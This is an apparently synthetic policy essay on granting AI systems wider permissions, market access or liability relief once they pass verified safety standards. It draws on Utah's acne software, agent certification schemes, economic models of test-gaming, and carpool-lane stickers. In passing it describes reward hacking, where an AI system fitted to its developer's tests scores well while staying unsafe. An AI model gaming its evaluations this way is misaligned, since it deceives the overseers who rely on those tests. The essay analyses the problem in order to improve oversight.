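# Granting operational privileges to AI systems that meet verified safety standards

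## What a safety privilege is and who can grant one

A safety privilege is a permission, a place of operation or a legal protection given only to AI systems or companies that meet a verified safety standard. Utah offers one to software that prescribes acne creams. At first, two doctors must approve every prescription the software writes. If the software agrees with the doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and misses no danger sign, the company may apply to send prescriptions out immediately and have the doctors review them weekly, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

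Similar bargains already exist for drivers. Clean cars can use carpool lanes, insurers give discounts to drivers who accept monitoring, and new drivers gain their full rights in stages. Interest in these bargains has spread to AI with the arrival of AI agents, systems that can browse, buy, write and run code, and handle accounts on people's behalf. An agent is more useful when it may do more unsupervised, so whoever controls its permissions can offer broader ones in exchange for meeting safety standards. It is still unclear whether this exchange makes agents safer or only makes them appear safer.

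### The parts of the bargain

Every safety privilege has a standard, a verification, a reward and a way to revoke it. The standard is the level of safety that a system or company must meet to receive the privilege. For the acne software, it is the 95% agreement plus a clean record on "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that require the software to halt and pass the patient to a person. Verification is the check, by test, audit or monitoring, that the applicant meets the standard. Here doctors do most of the checking, and outside auditors examine the decision logs. If the applicant passes, someone issues a certificate, the formal finding that unlocks the privilege. In this case, the state's approval of the move to lighter review serves as the certificate. Revocation is the withdrawal of the privilege. A serious failure sends the software back to full review by doctors, and the Utah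 office can end the whole agreement at any time and for any reason.

A safety privilege differs from a driving licence, which everyone needs in order to drive, because a company without the privilege can still operate on narrower terms. But if most websites came to turn away uncertified agents, the certificate would in effect be a licence.

An applicant for a safety privilege bears the burden of proof and gets nothing until it has established a safety record. With a fine, the regulator must find a breach before it can take anything away.

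A safety privilege gives its holder more freedom to act, rather than money. It costs the grantor little, so it appeals to governments that have no budget for subsidies. But it carries risks that a subsidy does not, because part of the reward for safety is the removal of a safeguard. The acne software that performs well, for example, receives less oversight afterwards. A certificate issued in error can therefore do more damage than a wasted grant.

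### What the reward can be, and who can give it

Rewards come in three forms. The first is wider permissions, which let the holder do more where it already works. *Soei* (2026), a design for teams of coding agents, sets out five levels. At the lowest, an agent may only propose code and a person applies every change, while at the highest it merges and deploys code on its own within a policy. The second is a new domain of deployment, such as a website, road or market that was previously closed to the holder. The third is liability relief, usually through a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a party from some liability if it meets stated conditions. A holder can receive one form without the others. Utah relaxes its own enforcement of professional rules for the companies in its programme, but patients keep every right to sue, and each company must carry insurance or insure itself.

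Only a government can suspend its own rules or limit lawsuits, but it can leave the checking to others. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body, licensed or approved by a government, that checks AI systems or developers against safety goals. Proposed liability bills would make a safe harbour depend on an IVO's certificate.

Websites and platforms decide whom they let in. Cloudflare, whose network filters traffic for many websites, keeps a list of verified bots and removes any service that breaches its requirements. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a class for agents that act for individual users. The service that runs them must sign its requests cryptographically, and the agents must follow a policy. Visa, the payment network, developed a protocol with Cloudflare so that shops can recognise what Visa's product chief called "a registered and certified agent"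 (Axios, *Visa preps for AI holiday shoppers, agentic commerce*, 2025). This sort of signature establishes whose agent is making a request, but a shop could easily mistake it for assurance that the agent will behave safely.

Platforms also have a commercial interest in banning automated access, because a ban that keeps out fraud can keep out competitors too. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyses this problem with an economic model. It compares full control by the platform, full control by the user, and a middle course in which the platform may refuse an uncertified agent but may not refuse a certified one merely for being automated. The middle course wastes the least value in the paper's simulations, which are illustrative and do not estimate any real dispute.

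Insurers can make cover depend on a certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. AIUC's founder told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice agents, obtained the certificate and tells business customers that they can now insure against, for example, an agent giving someone wrong information. The insurer pays but the liability stays where it was, so this is not quite liability relief. The certified company gains customers who would otherwise have hesitated.

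AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC itself would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That is a better answer than most certifiers could give, but it covers only harms that lead to an insurance claim.

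Finally, an AI developer can limit who uses its own models. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) introduced a scheme in which security researchers can request more capable or more permissive models than the public gets. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do towards verifying who uses them.

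### Who holds the privilege

In OpenAI's scheme, the user holds the privilege. In Utah, the developer holds it, and each agreement covers only one named company, one product and one set of tasks. In *Soei*, the AI system itself holds it. A coding agent moves up a level for a class of tasks when its test scores are high enough, and moves down automatically when they fall, for instance after a model upgrade.

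The difference matters because a reward can only motivate someone who stands to gain or lose by it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents are not legal entities. An agent therefore cannot pay a fine or go to court over a lost permission. When a coding agent "earns" a level, the engineers who build and tune it are the ones responding to the incentive. If they work for the firm that sets the gates, the firm is on both sides of the arrangement, which may still be good engineering practice but puts no outside pressure on anyone.

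How long a certificate stays valid also depends on who or what holds it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "autonomy certificates", which an outside body would issue to a developer and which would cap how independently an agent may act. Each certificate would apply to one configuration of model, prompts and tools in one setting. If the agent gains a new tool that can alter a database, the certificate may lapse until the developer repeats the procedure, perhaps in a shortened form. Certifying whole companies would avoid this repeated work, but Chan and colleagues warn that it could achieve little if many users modify agents and run their own. Checks on users may catch customers with bad intentions but will miss faults in the model.

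### Why certified parties may look safer than they are

If certified systems turn out to have fewer accidents than uncertified ones, the certificate may not be the reason.

Some pools give children who can swim 25 metres a wristband that admits them to the deep end. Some children take lessons to earn it and become better swimmers. This change in behaviour, caused by the reward, is the incentive effect. Others already swim for a club, and their wristband is a windfall, a reward that goes to someone who would have met the standard anyway. A few learn to push off the bottom while the lifeguard is looking elsewhere. They are gaming the test, which means putting effort into passing it without gaining the safety it is meant to show.

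In an invented example, the pool hands out 100 wristbands, 70 to club swimmers, 20 to children who took lessons and 10 to the bottom-pushers. Over the summer, the wearers need far fewer rescues than the other children. Most of that gap is a selection effect, the difference that arises because safer (or less safe) parties choose to take part. The wristband made the 20 children who took lessons safer and let 10 weak swimmers into deep water. Whether the scheme did any good depends on those 30 children, but comparing wearers with non-wearers mostly measures the club swimmers.

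Certification can also attract less trustworthy applicants. Chan and colleagues cite Edelman's 2009 evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from the firm TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. A dubious site has more to gain from a certificate than a site people already trust, and TRUSTe often did not do the checks it claimed to do.

### Rewards or mandates

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues for rewarding companies for safety instead of ordering them to be safe, or at least for trying rewards first, though these traps might make a government prefer orders. Arbel uses "catalytic regulation" to mean positive incentives that steer market forces towards safety, whereas traditional rules rely on mandates and penalties. His list includes tax credits for safety research, tax reductions for customers who choose certified AI services, and public honours.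 Much of the list is subsidy or prestige. The item closest to a safety privilege is an "AI Safety Charter", which would give firms that demonstrate leadership in safety priority in federal purchasing, quicker security clearances, simpler compliance procedures and access to government datasets.

Arbel's argument for rewards is partly political. He writes that mandates face organised resistance in Washington, while senators could support rewards without having to defend restrictions on American companies. That reason depends on the current politics. His more durable reason is that nobody yet knows quite what to mandate. Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, nine years before US law required belts in new cars, but "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI", he writes. Rewards could encourage the search for an equivalent, and the resulting practices could later inform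 binding rules.

A reward needs a standard too, and if regulators cannot write one for a mandate, it is not obvious how they can write one for a certificate. Arbel would start with common-sense criteria and revise them once or twice a year. That seems tolerable for a tax credit, where a poor standard wastes some money, but it is harder to accept where passing the test removes a human reviewer or a victim's right to sue.

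He also expects rewards to shape culture, meaning what engineers do when nobody is watching. His examples are Volvo and the American nuclear industry, which founded its own safety body after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They show that companies can improve safety before the law requires it, but neither was responding to a government reward, so they are weak evidence that one would work.

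*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) gives an economic reason that does not depend on culture. Buyers cannot tell a careful AI company from one that merely uses the same language, so they discount every claim equally, and the careful company never recovers what it spent. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Legal minimums do not solve this problem, and companies may do no more than the law requires. A credible certificate that came with a valuable benefit would give them a reason to do more.

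The main objection is that a company releasing a dangerous product already owes care to the people it may hurt, and a basic duty should not need a reward. Cities don't let restaurants stay open later for serving safe food, for example. Making a minimum standard compulsory and rewarding only what exceeds it partly answers the objection. This works well enough when the reward is access to a new market, but badly when it is liability relief, because the people the product injures lose compensation.

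Companies can also game a reward. Arbel concedes that many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a company could present ordinary progress as safety work. He replies that AI companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, and that elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational. That may be true of a modest subsidy, but the argument is weaker for larger rewards, and exclusive access to a market or protection from lawsuits could be worth far more than a tax credit. The reply also leaves out windfalls, since a company could collect the credit, without any deception, for research it had already planned. A larger reward strengthens both the motive to become safe and the motive to fake it. Which motive wins depends on how much faking costs, a trade-off that formal models make precise.

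### Four questions for any such bargain

To show that the reward changes behaviour, researchers have to separate its incentive effect from selection (safer parties are more likely to qualify) and windfalls (some parties would have met the standard anyway), since either could explain a safer record among the holders. Ideally, they would compare similar parties with and without the offer, or the same parties before and after it.

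Whether an applicant can fake meeting the standard depends as much on the tester as on the test. A firm that chooses and pays its own auditor may not need to game the test, because the auditor has an incentive to pass the firm.

A privilege may place almost no burden on the grantor and still leave other people worse off. Drivers in the ordinary lanes are worse off if the carpool lane fills up, and an injured person is worse off if a safe harbour blocks their claim. When most privileges go to those who would have been safe anyway, these people are burdened for little added safety.

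A grantor can often revoke a privilege easily on paper. Participants in Utah's programme, for example, have no property right in it. But Zhang and Xu identify a drawback to letting platforms withdraw access at whim, which is that companies that fear losing access after spending money on a platform will spend less in the first place, including on compliance. They propose protecting a company's access for as long as it meets the standard and letting the platform refuse access once it does not. This requires someone to keep checking after certification and to be willing to act on a bad result, even when the holder's business, and perhaps its customers, have come to depend on the privilege.

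## Economic models of rewards for passing a safety test

Economic models of rewards for passing a safety test mostly use invented numbers, so they cannot show how much any actual privilege improves safety. They can help identify the conditions necessary for a reward to work, and some of their predictions are specific enough to test against real behaviour.

### A firm that cannot cheat

Zhang and Xu's middle course, Certified Delegation, requires a platform to admit certified agents but lets it refuse others. Their model has three parties: a user, the company that supplies the agent, and the platform. Each first decides how much to invest and cannot get the money back. They then bargain over the value they create together.

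The company's investment, i, reduces the cost of the risk that its agent imposes on the platform and on outsiders:

K(i) = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁ · i)

Here ρ₀ is the risk cost with no investment, and ρ₁ measures how well investment reduces it. The simulation sets ρ₀ at 0.15 and ρ₁ at 2. One unit of investment then cuts the risk cost from 0.15 to 0.05, but a second unit cuts it only to 0.03.

The certifier announces a threshold, K̄. If K(i) is at or below K̄, the agent has protected access, and otherwise the platform may refuse it. Solving for i gives the least that the company must invest to qualify:

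minimum i = (ρ₀ / K̄ − 1) / ρ₁

A threshold of 0.05 therefore demands 1 unit, and a stricter threshold of 0.03 demands 2.

Protected access is valuable because it strengthens the company's bargaining position with the platform. Without it, the platform can threaten to shut the company out unless the company gives up much of the profit, which economists call "hold-up". A certificate weakens this threat because the user and the company could carry on without the platform's cooperation, though at a lower value. Under the model's bargaining rule, the company's reward for qualifying is one-sixth of that lower value.

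The company compares its profit at the minimum investment needed to pass, less the cost of certification, with the most it could earn uncertified. If certification is more profitable and the standard requires more investment than the company would otherwise have chosen, the company invests exactly enough to pass, because further investment would make the agent safer but win no more access. A company that would have exceeded the threshold anyway keeps its investment the same and collects a windfall.

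In the simulation, the company invests 1.01 when the platform can refuse any agent and 1.08 when users have an unconditional right to bring one. Under certification it invests 1.96, slightly more than the ideal of 1.89. Welfare, meaning the value produced minus the costs of risk and investment, falls short of the ideal by 19.5% under platform control, 17.5% under user control and 9.5% under certification. Unconditional access barely raises investment, so almost all of the increase under certification comes from making access conditional.

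The condition helps only within a limited range of thresholds, however. Zhang and Xu tried thresholds from 0.003 to 0.149, and only those between 0.022 and 0.047 beat both alternatives. By the formula above, these two limits correspond to minimum investments of about 2.9 and 1.1. At 0.047, the lenient end, the company must invest hardly more than it would with unconditional access, so a looser standard would have no effect. At 0.022, the strict end, the cost of complying cancels out the benefit. A certifier that misjudged how quickly investment reduces risk could easily set a threshold outside this range.

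The company also would not choose to meet the best threshold, 0.0305, for the sake of access alone. By the paper's formulas, protected access at that threshold is worth about 0.5 to the company, while raising investment from 1.01 to 1.96 costs it about 1.7. The company also keeps part of the extra output, but Zhang and Xu conclude that its private incentive may still fall short. They suggest strengthening it with lower access fees, liability credits, compliance bonds or subsidies. The 9.5% figure therefore assumes that someone has supplied the extra incentive.

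Very little of the gain comes from lower risk. Zhang and Xu break down the benefit in two further scenarios, scaled to assumed market sizes. In an online-shopping scenario loosely modelled on the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, more productive investment contributes $3.73 billion a year and lower risk contributes $0.05 billion. In a closed social network, the figures are $1.32 billion and $0.05 billion. The split partly reflects the low starting risk they chose, and it would change for a more dangerous agent. As it stands, the model supports certification more strongly as a way to open markets than as a way to prevent harm.

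Certification beat both alternatives in 13 of the 14 variants that Zhang and Xu tried. That count deserves only modest weight because the paper's list of variants still includes a note to check the list against the simulation code before submission.

### Noisy tests and early applicants

Zhang and Xu also consider a certifier that sees the agent's risk with a random error, rather than its true risk. To be confident in its verdict, this certifier must hold applicants to a stricter standard than the one it publishes. For example, if the published threshold is 0.03 and the certifier needs a margin of 0.005, the working threshold is 0.025 and the minimum investment rises from 2 units to 2.5. Even then, some unsafe agents will pass by chance and some safe ones will fail. Zhang and Xu would handle mistaken passes with monitoring and suspension after certification, and mistaken failures with appeals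 and retests. One benefit of the error is that the company no longer has a reason to stop investing exactly at the threshold, since investing a little more improves its chance of passing.

Some safe systems would still fail certification if mathematical proof replaced testing. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any certification method that never passes an unsafe agent must miss at least one safe agent, and it shows how to construct the missed agent from the method itself. A grantor therefore cannot treat the lack of a certificate as proof of danger. The theorem covers all possible programs, so it does not show how often a certifier would reject an ordinary product.

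Safety also costs some companies more than others. In the model, companies with costs below a cut-off apply for certificates and the rest do not. If a certifier tightened the standard, the applicants with the highest costs would drop out first. This selection effect is awkward because companies that find safety cheap would have bought more of it without any reward, so the earliest certificates tend to go to the companies whose behavior they change least. The companies that do not apply may be careless or simply small. Zhang and Xu warn that an unnecessarily expensive or opaque standard can become a barrier to newcomers.

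### Adding the option to game the test

In Zhang and Xu's model, a company cannot game the safety test. The model uses a single variable for everything the company spends on its agent, from making it work better to keeping proper logs, and every unit of spending lowers the risk, so the company can look safer only by being safer. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that one variable cannot separate productive work from safety work, and it also cannot separate either of them from work on passing the test.

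Suppose a company wants a privilege worth V. It can make its agent safe at a cost of 6 and pass the test with probability 0.9, or it can fit the agent to the test at a cost of 2, leaving it as dangerous as before, and pass with probability 0.6. Its expected profit is 0.9V − 6 from making the agent safe and 0.6V − 2 from fitting it to the test.

| Value of the privilege (V) | Profit from real safety | Profit from test-fitting | Best choice |
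|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.2 | −0.8 | Do neither |
| 5 | −1.5 | 1 | Fit the test |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | Fit the test |
| 15 | 7.5 | 7 | Become safe |

If the reward is worth less than about 3.3, the company ignores it. Between 3.3 and 13.3, the company games the test, and it becomes safe only above 13.3. Doubling the reward from 5 to 10 would therefore not improve safety. Arbel may be right that nobody would bother to game a modest reward, but in this example a reward below 3.3 wouldn't make the company safer either.

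Raising the reward above 13.3 makes real safety the better choice only because a safe agent passes more often than one fitted to the test. If both passed equally often, real safety would be 4 worse however valuable the privilege became. Retakes narrow the gap in pass rates in this example. If every applicant gets a free second attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing rises to 0.99 for the safe agent and 0.84 for the fitted one, so the privilege must be worth more than 26.7 for real safety to be the better choice.

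Checks after certification are often a cheaper remedy than a bigger reward. At V = 10, test-fitting earns 4 and real safety earns 3. Suppose a later check revokes the privilege from some of the test-fitters that passed, before they have gained anything from it, and never harms a safe agent. If it catches more than one in six, real safety becomes the better choice. If the check comes so late that a caught company has already enjoyed half the value, it must catch more than one in three. Slow revocation is therefore a weaker deterrent, even when the grantor has every legal power it needs. Even if both approaches pass 90% of the time, a prompt check is enough at V = 10 if it catches more than 44% of the test-fitters that passed.

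A better initial test could have the same effect. At V = 10, real safety becomes the better strategy once the share of fitted agents that pass falls from 60% to below half. A certifier can choose whichever improvement costs less, but it needs to know roughly how many fitted agents pass.

AI may be lowering the cost of test-fitting. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models machine-learning contests in which creative effort helps the organiser and mechanical effort only raises the score. Contestants put too much into mechanical effort, whose cost AI has lowered. In the example above, halving the cost of test-fitting to 1 would widen the range in which test-fitting wins from 3.3–13.3 to 1.7–16.7.

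### Effort moves to what the test measures

A company can also get a good score for a dangerous product without trying to cheat. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom studied a worker who has several tasks, or one task with several aspects, when the employer can measure only some of them. A strong reward for the measured part draws effort away from the rest. Their example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which tempts teachers to neglect whatever the tests leave out.

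If a certificate for AI agents depends on how reliably they refuse harmful requests, a developer might move engineers to that problem from a team working to stop agents from wrongly deleting files. The engineers are still doing honest safety work and the score improves, but the product may be more dangerous overall. That is worse than a windfall, which leaves safety unchanged. The grantor can measure more of the important risks or, where it can't, reduce the reward for the part it does measure. In the previous example, however, a small reward led only to test-fitting. A bigger reward helps when the test covers the important risks, but does harm when it covers only a few of them.

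*Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) distinguishes this drift of effort from manipulation, in which the applicant exploits the classification rules to look better than it is. In the paper's model, randomising the order of the tests to deter manipulation never helps.

The same pressure exists within the developer. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask model to a designer and an AI system, with the system optimising for the score. A company may therefore submit an agent for certification in good faith when training has already fitted that agent to the company's own tests. If the certifier's tests are similar, they will miss the same problems.

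### Cars that stop just past the line

American car taxes provide a test of Zhang and Xu's prediction that firms do just enough to qualify. The Gas Guzzler Tax charges carmakers for inefficient cars, and the charge falls in steps as fuel economy improves. From 1991, the tax was $5,400 on a car rated at 14.4 miles per gallon (mpg) and $4,500 on one rated at 14.5. Sallee and Slemrod (2010), in *Car Notches*, counted 99 taxed models that fell 0.1 mpg short of a step and 150 that landed exactly on one. If carmakers ignored the steps, the two counts should be roughly equal, and a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

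The bunching was heavier at 22.5 mpg, where the tax stops. From the overall spread of ratings, Sallee and Slemrod expected 57% of the models within one mpg of that line to be on the untaxed side, but found 82%. Light trucks, which are exempt from the tax, showed no such bunching at the steps, and neither did cars efficient enough to be well above the tax threshold. The bunching is therefore hard to explain as a quirk of engineering.

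In March 2007, Canada's government introduced rebates and taxes with similar steps. This came closer to an experiment because it apparently surprised carmakers, who had already designed and rated that year's models. Sallee and Slemrod looked at models that were just short of a better bracket in 2007 and had a different rating in 2008. Of those that finished near the step, 26 reached it or went slightly past, and only 3 fell slightly short.

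Carmakers can make small changes late in a car's design, such as lighter parts, low-friction lubricants, or panels under the car that smooth the airflow. These changes save fuel, so they are minimal compliance rather than gaming. A feature called "skip shift" looks more like gaming. At certain speeds it forces a manual gearbox from first gear straight to fourth, and many drivers believe that carmakers install it to reduce the tax. Owners can buy kits advertised as disabling it. But carmakers cannot gain much by repeating the test until they get a lucky result, because American rules require them to report every valid run and average the results. A certifier of AI agents could adopt the same rule.

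Car models that sold in large numbers were more likely to end up on the favourable side of a step, which makes sense if adjusting a model has a fixed cost that can be spread over many sales. Some makers of ultra-luxury cars seemed not to care about the steps, perhaps because their customers would hardly notice a few hundred dollars. By the same logic, a certificate for AI agents would appeal most to large developers with many customers, and least to companies to which the privilege matters little.

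Steps also misdirect effort. The tax averages about $800 per mpg. If a car is a tenth of an mpg short of an $800 step, gaining that tenth saves the full $800, a reward of $8,000 per mpg. The same improvement saves nothing for a car that has just reached the step. If each mpg is worth $800 to society, as Sallee and Slemrod assume, the late adjustments cost society a net $10.50 per car in the taxed range, whereas a smooth tax would have produced a gain of $2.70 per car.

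This is an argument for granting permissions in many small steps, as *Soei* does with its five levels, instead of one large one. But Sallee and Slemrod cite simulations by Blinder and Rosen (1985) in which a single step could produce more change per dollar than a smooth subsidy, because it spent less on people who would have acted anyway. A grantor that worries mainly about such windfalls might prefer one demanding threshold.

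The car evidence supports the prediction well, but it comes from an unusually precise test. A carmaker can aim for a target to within a tenth of an mpg because the laboratory procedure gives consistent results. Tests of AI systems are noisier, so developers would probably aim for a margin above the passing score, and their results would bunch less tightly.

### Lighter inspection as the reward

Utah's acne software earns less frequent review by doctors. Harrington (1988) modelled a similar reward in environmental regulation to explain why many firms obey the rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) set out his model and tested it on students in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*.

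The regulator divides firms into a trusted group and a watched group. In the laboratory version, inspectors check trusted firms 20% of the time and fine them 50 for a violation. They check watched firms 50% of the time and fine them 300 for a violation. A trusted firm caught breaking the rules joins the watched group, and a watched firm found to be complying has some chance of returning to the trusted group.

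Suppose obeying the rules costs a firm 200 each period. In the watched group, the average fine for breaking them is 150, so a firm that considered only the current period would break them. But if passing an inspection gives the firm a 90% chance of returning to the trusted group, it does better to obey, because it pays 50 more now for the prospect of lighter inspection later. The regulator gets more compliance than fines alone would produce, an effect economists call leverage.

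Firms want lighter inspection partly because it lets them break the rules. In Harrington's model, firms with low compliance costs always obey and firms with very high costs never do. Firms in between obey when they are closely inspected but cheat once they are in the trusted group. With the figures above, such a firm would spend about 69% of its time in the trusted group and cheat for all of it. These firms have an incentive to cheat when inspection is light, although Gray and Shadbegian (2005) summarise the model as one in which the lightly inspected firms are "assumed to behave well".

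Making it easier to regain trusted status can increase or reduce compliance. The firm with compliance costs of 200 would otherwise always violate the rules, but a 90% chance of return leads it to comply part of the time. A firm with costs of 100 would comply in the watched group anyway, because the average fine there is higher than its costs. Cutting its chance of return from 90% to 10% would reduce the time it spends in violation from 69% to 20%, so a grantor should restore a lost privilege slowly to a firm like that.

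Cason and Gangadharan gave 114 students these choices and paid them according to their results. In the trusted group, students broke the rules between 73% and 93% of the time when the model predicted they would. In the watched group, the prospect of lighter inspection reduced violations, but by much less than the model predicted. With costs of 200, raising the chance of return to the trusted group from 10% to 90% should have cut violations from 100% to zero, but it cut them only from 49% to 37%.

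The cited field evidence is more limited. Helland (1998) found that regulators inspected American pulp and paper firms more often for one or two quarters after catching them in violation, so regulators behave somewhat as the model assumes. Eckert (2004) found that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, but only slightly.

Harrington's explanation of the puzzle is not the only one. *Regulatory dealing* proposes that an agency tolerates violations in some places in return for better compliance in others. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results may not hold when firms differ and the regulator does not know their compliance costs. AI regulators are in that position, since developers know far more than regulators do about the cost of making a system safe.

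Other inspection schemes may do better than Harrington's. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) proposes moving firms into the watched group at random and letting them out only after a clean inspection. This needs fewer inspections than Harrington's scheme because regulators don't have to inspect the trusted group to decide which firms to move.

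After a violation, auditing an agent's past behavior may deter cheating better than auditing its future behavior. Cason and Gangadharan describe an experiment by Alm and colleagues (1993) on audit rules. When being caught led to audits of future periods, people cheated until they were audited, then reported honestly until the extra scrutiny ended. When it led to audits of earlier periods, they complied more, because they could no longer escape the penalty for what they had already done. Environmental inspectors often cannot use this approach, because they cannot measure last year's emissions. But auditors can review an AI agent's past behavior if it keeps reliable logs. One bad finding could then lead to an audit of the whole period in which the agent was trusted with light review, which would make cheating during that period much less attractive.

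Greenberg (1984) modeled the equivalent of permanent revocation by adding a third group, for habitual offenders, from which no firm could return. Violations fell dramatically in his model. But if inspectors sometimes mistake an obedient firm for a violator, every firm eventually ends up in that group. A grantor whose tests are noisy therefore needs to offer some way to regain privileges.

### What companies would do without a reward

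Whether a privilege produces a windfall depends on how safe companies would have been without it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this baseline with one provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The agencies lose money and reputation from these accidents, so they pay for extra safety training. The provider also has a reason to invest, because it can charge more for a safer model.

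Each agency wants an advantage over its rivals, so the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because its safety work benefits every agency but it negotiates its fee with each one separately and never recovers the full value.

Tsoy then adds regulation. A minimum standard for the finished products changes nothing if the market already exceeds it. A privilege granted for meeting such a standard would reward every recipient for what it already does. A standard above the market level raises investment but reduces profits, and a very strict one may lead firms to stop using the model.

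Auditing the provider forces it to invest more, but the agencies respond by doing less of their own safety training. By Tsoy's formulas, the two changes cancel out until the provider's work alone exceeds the total the agencies wanted. Below that point, the audit shifts the cost of safety from the agencies to the provider without making any chatbot safer. This matters for deciding who should hold a certificate, because one attached to the underlying model could reward real work by its developer and still leave the products people use no safer.

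Larger fines for accidents also raise investment and reduce profits. Subsidies raise both, but the regulator has to fund them. A subsidy increases total safety only if it goes to the agencies when they do their own safety training, and to the provider when they don't. Tsoy does not model safety privileges, which might offer the benefits of a subsidy without the regulator having to fund them. His main measure of welfare also leaves out harm to consumers from accidents, which would be much of the harm caused by a badly awarded privilege.

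Tsoy's finding that a weak standard is harmless at worst is also uncertain. In a model by Laufer and colleagues (2025), weak regulation can reduce investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. His own model assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that nobody can game and fines large enough to make everyone comply. It covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, but not catastrophic risks.

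## Carpool-lane access as a reward for clean cars and full cars

Carpool-lane access rewards clean cars and shared rides rather than safety, but it is structured like a safety privilege, and researchers can evaluate it using twenty years of sales and traffic records. From 2005 until September 2025, California let drivers of qualifying clean cars travel alone in its carpool lanes, and it issued more than a million stickers for those cars.

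Traffic engineers call these lanes "managed lanes", which the Metropolitan Transportation Commission's *Managed Lanes Implementation Plan* defines as freeway lanes set apart by occupancy rules, prices or limits on access. A carpool lane admits vehicles carrying at least two or three people. An express toll lane charges solo drivers and is free or cheaper for carpools. Some of the first carpool lanes began as bus lanes. According to the International Transport Forum, planners found that even frequent buses used only a fraction of the space, so they let in vans and large carpools, and later smaller ones. Giving clean cars stickers that let them use the lanes looked like another way to fill spare room at no cost.

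Clean cars qualify differently from full cars. The state decides once which models are clean enough for a sticker. In 2005 it chose hybrids that achieved at least 45 miles per gallon, and their owners paid $8 for the sticker, which stayed with the car when it changed owners. An owner can hardly fake the model of a registered car, but the sticker certifies how the carmaker built the car, not how anyone uses it, so a plug-in hybrid qualified even if its owner never plugged it in.

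Occupancy can change from trip to trip, so the driver declares it. In the San Francisco Bay Area's express lanes, drivers set a switch on their toll tag to the number of people in the car, and the highway patrol enforces the rule, according to *Using Bay Area Express Lanes*.

### Did lane access sell clean cars?

Avis, Li and Springel (2025), in *Beyond the Early Era of EVs*, used the growth of California's carpool network as an experiment. Electric cars qualified for carpool stickers throughout the study period, 2012 to 2024, but a sticker was of little use in a neighbourhood until a carpool lane opened within five miles. The study covers 4,323 census tracts of about 4,000 people each. It compares new-car registrations in tracts that gained a lane with those in tracts that never had one.

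On the most cautious estimate, a new lane raised the electric share of new cars by 1.2 percentage points, or 16% of the average share. The electric share includes plug-in hybrids, but almost all of the increase came from fully electric cars. The simplest comparison gives 4.5 points. That figure probably includes growth that dense, well-off areas would have seen anyway, because it falls to 1.2 or 1.3 once the study allows different kinds of tract to follow different trends. In the year before a lane opened, the electric share followed the same trend in both groups. Afterwards the gap widened gradually, as expected if people respond when they next replace a car.

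The reward changed the behaviour of only a minority of the people who received it. At the average share of about 7%, roughly five in six electric-car buyers near a new lane would have bought one anyway. Sheldon and DeShazo (2017), whom Avis and colleagues cite, credited lane access with a quarter of California's plug-in sales between 2010 and 2013, which implies that the other three quarters would have happened without it. Drivers rated its influence higher, with 59% in a 2013 survey calling lane access "extremely" or "very important" to their decision to buy.

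The increase came entirely from tracts with above-median incomes, and it was larger where commutes were long and from 2018 onwards. These breakdowns deserve less weight than the headline figure, because they rest on the simplest comparison, and richer tracts may have been taking up electric cars faster for other reasons. The effect later rose from 2.7 points to 4.8, but electric cars went from under 1% of new cars in most tracts to over 25% in half of them, so the proportion of electric-car buyers persuaded by lane access probably fell.

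An earlier study, *Giving green to get green* (Gallagher and Muehlegger, 2011), compared tax breaks and other incentives across American states and found no significant link between lane access and hybrid sales. Diamond (2009) found none either. In California, the design of the scheme may explain much of this. The state capped the stickers at 75,000, later 85,000, and offered them to the owners of some 65,000 hybrids already on its roads to avoid penalising early adopters. About two thirds of the stickers went to those cars. The state had issued the last sticker by February 2007, so anyone who bought a new hybrid after that did not get lane access.

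*The End of the Express Road for Hybrid Vehicles*, which used changes to the privilege in two states, also found no significant effect on sales when lane access began. When access ended, sales of the covered cars fell by 14.4%. Taken at face value, this means that offering a privilege and then withdrawing it may lead to fewer clean car sales than never offering it. But a comparison of sales just before and just after access began could easily miss an effect that built up slowly, as it did near California's new lanes.

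### What carpoolers paid

California's legislators saw no downside to the stickers, and the bill's author called them a "win, win, win". In *The Effects of Regulation in the Presence of Multiple Unpriced Externalities*, Bento, Kaffine and colleagues (2014) calculated how much the stickers harmed the people already using the lane.

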